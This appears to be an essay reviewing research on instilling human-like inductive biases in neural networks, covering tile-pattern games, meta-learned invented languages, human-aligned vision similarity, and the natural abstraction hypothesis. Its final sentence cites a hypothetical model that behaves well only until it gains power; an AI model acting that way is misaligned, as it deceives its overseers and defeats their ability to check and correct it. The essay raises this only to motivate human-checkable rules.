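In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) first collected patterns that people find natural. Each participant saw a four-by-four board of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and guessed the covered tile's color, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant got the completed board with a different tile covered. The boards that came up most often show what people expect simple patterns to look like, and the researchers kept the 500 most common.

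For comparison, they trained a small network to fill in covered tiles on these boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then had it generate new boards from random starting tiles, with people making none of the choices. These boards had about as many red tiles as people's boards (7.4 on average versus 8.4, not a significant difference).

Each board became a level in a game. The player starts with one red tile showing and has to uncover the other red tiles, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each white tile. People did better on the human-made boards than on the machine-made ones. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did the reverse, although it had trained only on human-made boards.

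Kumar and colleagues then trained other agents to also predict a vector that encoded either the board or a description of it. People wrote some of the descriptions, 9 to 12 for each board. The table shows which kind of unfamiliar board each agent did better on.

| What the agent also had to predict | Better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made boards (p < 0.0001) |
| The board itself, tile by tile | Neither (p = 0.252) |
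| Automatic descriptions listing the row and column of each red tile | Machine-made boards (p = 0.0016) |
| People's descriptions | People's boards (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs that draw the board with basic pen movements | Neither (p = 0.11) |
| Programs that can also reuse sequences of movements as new commands | People's boards (p < 0.0001) |

Only people's descriptions and the programs with reusable commands produced the human pattern. Both tend to be short because they use abstractions. One reusable command drew what a person had described as a "U shape". Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only if the program-writing system could create new commands.

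Kumar and colleagues conclude that abstraction is the key factor. The other rows of the table support this conclusion, since an agent that predicts every tile has complete information about the board and still doesn't show the human pattern. But the comparison only shows which boards an agent does better on, not whether it uncovers tiles in the order a person would or for the same reasons.

### Made-up languages, including the mistakes

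In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack an ability that people have. Someone who learns the verb "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards" and "skip around a cone twice". Researchers call this ability systematicity, but it differs from Gentner's systematicity, which is a preference for connected relations.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested systematic generalization with an invented language. Some words stand for colored circles, such as "dax" for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one. Other words are operations, such as "fep", which makes the circle before it appear three times, and "kiki", which swaps the order of what comes before and after it. Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and then translated 10 new instructions. Many of their mistakes followed other simple rules.

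| Instruction | Correct answer | Common kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | Red, red, red | Red and one other color, as if every word meant one circle |
| dax kiki lug | Blue, red | Red, blue, which keeps the order of the words |

Lake and Baroni trained a network for the task with *meta-learning*, which means training on many small learning problems so that the network gets better at learning new ones. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 problems, each with its own randomly generated grammar, and had to work out the words' meanings in each problem from the examples provided. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it the language that people had learned, whose grammar had not appeared in training.

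They also trained it to make mistakes. The target answer followed the grammar in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, it imitated one of the human errors, either by giving each word one circle or by sometimes swapping what came before and after an operation. They chose this ratio to match people's accuracy.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
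| Share of errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similar accuracy in the first row is expected, because the researchers built it into the training data. But the network did learn to apply both the correct method and the typical mistakes to a language it had never seen. An identical network trained only on the 14 examples, without meta-learning, got none of the 10 new instructions right in any of 10 runs.

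Lake and Baroni also calculated how probable people's answers were under each model. On a logarithmic scale, where numbers closer to zero are better, their network scored −358.1. A version trained only on correct answers scored −496.9, so training on errors made the network a much better model of people. But a hand-written program with the grammar and the same kinds of mistakes built in scored −357.2, practically the same as the network, so the designers could also have programmed the prior that the network learned.

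The network did better than such a program in a second experiment, where 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions without seeing any examples. Most gave each word one circle, kept the circles in the order of the words and never gave two instructions the same meaning. A network trained on some of these people's answers predicted the others' answers with a score of −693.1, compared with −1,008.5 for a program with those three tendencies written in. People's guesses evidently had other regularities that the researchers had not written into the program.

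On two standard tests, the method reduced errors on new words and new word combinations to below 1%, but its error rate was 100% on the parts that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures. Training therefore did not produce a general ability to combine words. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new problem resembles the training problems, even if the answers are new.

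### Similarity judgments for vision models

The networks in both experiments were small and worked with artificial patterns. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted large vision models already trained on photographs. Such models represent each image as a vector and tend to treat images as similar if their vectors are close. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their texture, color or background was similar. A learner that relies on this model and sees one photo of a lizard labeled "animal" could reasonably conclude that a fern is an animal too.

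The training signal came from a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. An existing collection has 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, but it covers only 1,854 images. The researchers used it to adjust a *teacher*, a strong vision model. This raised the teacher's agreement with people's choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. The maximum possible was about 67%, because people disagree. The researchers then had the teacher pick the odd one out in 10 million new sets of three images, and trained other models to reproduce its choices.

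The other models learned how confident the teacher was as well as what it chose. Suppose the teacher gives a lizard and a snake a similarity of 2, the lizard and a fern 1, and the snake and the fern 0. Applying softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(lizard and snake belong together) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 66.5%

The other two pairs get 24.5% and 9.0%. A model trained on all three numbers learns that the fern is probably the odd one out and that the lizard resembles the fern more than the snake does.

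The researchers tested the models on new choices by 473 people. The biggest change was on sets of three images from very different categories. In a preprint of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) also report a control whose teacher had not learned from human choices. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with the majority of people on these sets.

| Model, and what it first trained on | Before | After learning from the unadjusted teacher | After learning from the human-like teacher |
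|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, labeled images | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B, labeled images | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP, images with captions | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, images alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. An individual agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time, so the adjusted models predicted the majority answer better than a typical person did.

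Human-like similarity also seemed to help the models learn from very few examples. With one labeled image per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But the control shows that most of this gain came from the teacher and the training method rather than people's choices. The human-like teacher did better than the unadjusted one in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but significant advantage (p < 0.01).

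The models also became more robust. Every model improved on tests in which it learns a category such as "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and has to recognize others, such as poodles. On photographs chosen because vision models misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Even the teacher model got better at these tests after training on its own judgments, and some of the other models overtook it on one of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues see this as a hint that the human part of the training data matters more here than the part from the teacher.

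This human-like prior captures shared attributes, such as lizards and snakes both being animals, but not the relations that matter for analogies. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context or higher-order relations, so nothing in the training would lead a model to match a beaker of water with a cup of hot coffee based on what causes the flow in each.

### Where human-like priors come from

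Researchers disagree about whether designers need to build such priors in. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, summarize the older case for building them in before arguing against it. According to that case, babies seem to have biases toward tracking objects and inferring causes. Until recently, only programs with explicit symbols and rules could reproduce people's biases, while networks trained from scratch often learned shallow shortcuts, even from perfectly systematic data. Chollet's list of innate priors for grid puzzles and the built-in relational architectures come from the same line of thought.

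The best current evidence for this position is how much data networks need. Language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million. When researchers train language models on that smaller amount, they perform much worse. If two learners see the same data and only one learns the language, the other must be missing a useful prior. A designer doesn't necessarily have to supply that prior, since human priors came from evolution, which had far longer than one childhood to produce them.

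Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks can learn human-like priors. They describe a set of learning problems in which each category has a characteristic shape. A network that trains on many such problems acquires a bias toward shape, so it will use shape in a new problem where color fits the examples equally well. If the training answers are reversed so that color determines the category, the same network acquires a bias toward color. Lake and Baroni's experiment is good evidence for this position because they used a standard transformer, and only the training made it generalize as people do. Li and Webb's finding that even a network without attention can learn an abstract rule from varied data also supports this position.

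Ordinary training may already favor abstractions to some extent. Young children say sentences like "you can't happy me", which suggests they have learned a sentence pattern and are extending it to new words. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tests whether language models also learn such patterns before they learn how individual words behave, and argues that abstraction drives language learning.

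But Griffiths and colleagues concede that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as language, computer code, mathematics or artificial grammars. Lake and Baroni wrote the procedure that produced their 100,000 grammars and chose which human errors to include, so they had moved their design decisions from the network to its training data. Kumar and colleagues avoided some of these decisions by collecting descriptions from people, who supplied abstractions that nobody had to list in advance.

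The two approaches can also work together. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) presents a program that uses Bayes' rule by design but learns its prior from people. It states possible rules as English sentences and translates them into short computer programs to check them against the examples. A program's prior probability is a sum over all the sentences that could lead to it:

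P(program) = Σ P(sentence) × P(program | sentence)

For instance, "replace the last letter by its successor" might have a probability of 0.2 and "move the last letter one step forward" 0.1. If both always translate into the same program and no other sentence does, that program's prior is their sum, 0.3. The sentence probabilities come from a language model, adjusted until the system's judgments match people's. A rule that is easy to say in English therefore starts with an advantage over one that uses "grue".

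A third position, called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that capable learners will arrive at similar concepts anyway, because the world's structure makes some concepts more useful than others. It resembles the view of philosophers who answered Goodman by appealing to natural properties.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one learner can translate its concept into another's, even if they describe the world differently. Suppose two observers each see a separate batch of 1,000 tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias explains everything the two batches have in common, so an observer who knows the bias can learn nothing more about one batch from the other. Each observer can also estimate the bias closely from one batch alone. A quantity with both properties is a *natural latent*. The paper proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient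 to guarantee that the translation is possible.

The theorem applies only where natural latents exist. It doesn't establish how much of the world has them, or whether concepts such as "honest" or "what the user wanted" are among them. The paper gives intuitive reasons to expect that learners with limited capacity will tend to find natural latents, but does not prove it. Two learners may also share a concept and still prefer different rules that use it. For example, an agent could have a good concept of a coin and still run past the coin to the wall.

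The experimental evidence is mixed. *MAME* (2026) quotes the related "Platonic representation hypothesis", that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared model of reality. In its experiments, vision models resembled people in how they process high-level features but not low-level ones. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), networks with various designs, sizes and kinds of training all matched human judgments well, though the depth of the best match varied between networks.

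Muttenthaler and colleagues, by contrast, found that their vision models organized images in quite different ways before learning from the human-like teacher and in similar ways afterward. That counts against the idea that training on photographs is enough. But the hypothesis is about capable learners, and the classifiers that started close to chance were small and had trained on relatively few images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of the sets from different categories without adjustment, about as often as an individual person did.

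Gemini's result fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it fits the second position equally well, because Gemini learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Even a vision model trained without captions learns from photographs that people chose to take. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need capable models trained on data that people neither wrote nor selected. The current evidence is enough to reject the claim that human-like priors must be designed into the network, but it doesn't show that they would appear without human influence on the training data.

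### When human priors are unwanted

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, call for AI alignment to include how machines generalize. People are good at learning from a few examples, combining ideas and coping with unfamiliar situations, while statistical learning systems are better at handling large and complex data. To work with such a system, people need to be able to assess its output and see the reasons for it. Ilievski and colleagues add that the system can reach its generalizations differently from people, as long as the results fit human concepts.

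One objection to this training is that human priors can be wrong. Ilievski and colleagues mention stereotyping as a typical human overgeneralization. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures. A model trained on the majority's choices learns the majority's view of what is similar. Lake and Baroni's network made mistakes that the version trained only on correct answers was not taught to make. Such mistakes are useful for studying people but not for translating instructions.

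A human-like prior can also hurt performance when people did not create the patterns. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained on people's descriptions did worse on machine-made boards than the agent without them (p = 0.021). Patterns in nature need not be ones that people find simple, either. Suppose a scientist's prior odds on the true rule are one to a million, and each observation doubles those odds. The odds reach about even after 20 observations, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A system that started at one to a thousand would need only 10. Beger and colleagues had this kind of advantage in mind when they welcomed unfamiliar patterns in the study of protein sequences.

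The usual reply is that a rule people understand is easier to check, because they can find its failures before they happen. In Yudkowsky's story about the tank detector, anyone who learned that the network was going only by the brightness of the picture would know to test it on tanks photographed in different weather. Someone who knew only that the network had classified every picture correctly would not know which distinguishing example to look for.

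This is a good reason to want rules that people can understand, but human-like behavior does not guarantee such rules. Muttenthaler and colleagues' models pick the same image as the odd one out as most people do, but give no reason. Ilievski and colleagues consider alignment of results alone sufficient for teamwork, but people would still have to judge the system by its past answers, which always fit more than one rule. A stated reason helps only if the system uses it, and the models in *PotARCin* often contradicted rules they had written down correctly.

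A system without a human-like prior can still produce a rule that people can check. It could search among rules that no person would consider, then state the one it found in terms that people can test. In protein research, scientists can also check a prediction against an experiment, whether or not they understand how the system reached it. People have more reason to require a familiar kind of rule when the decisive experiment is too dangerous to run, as in Arvan's example of a model that behaves well only until it gains power.
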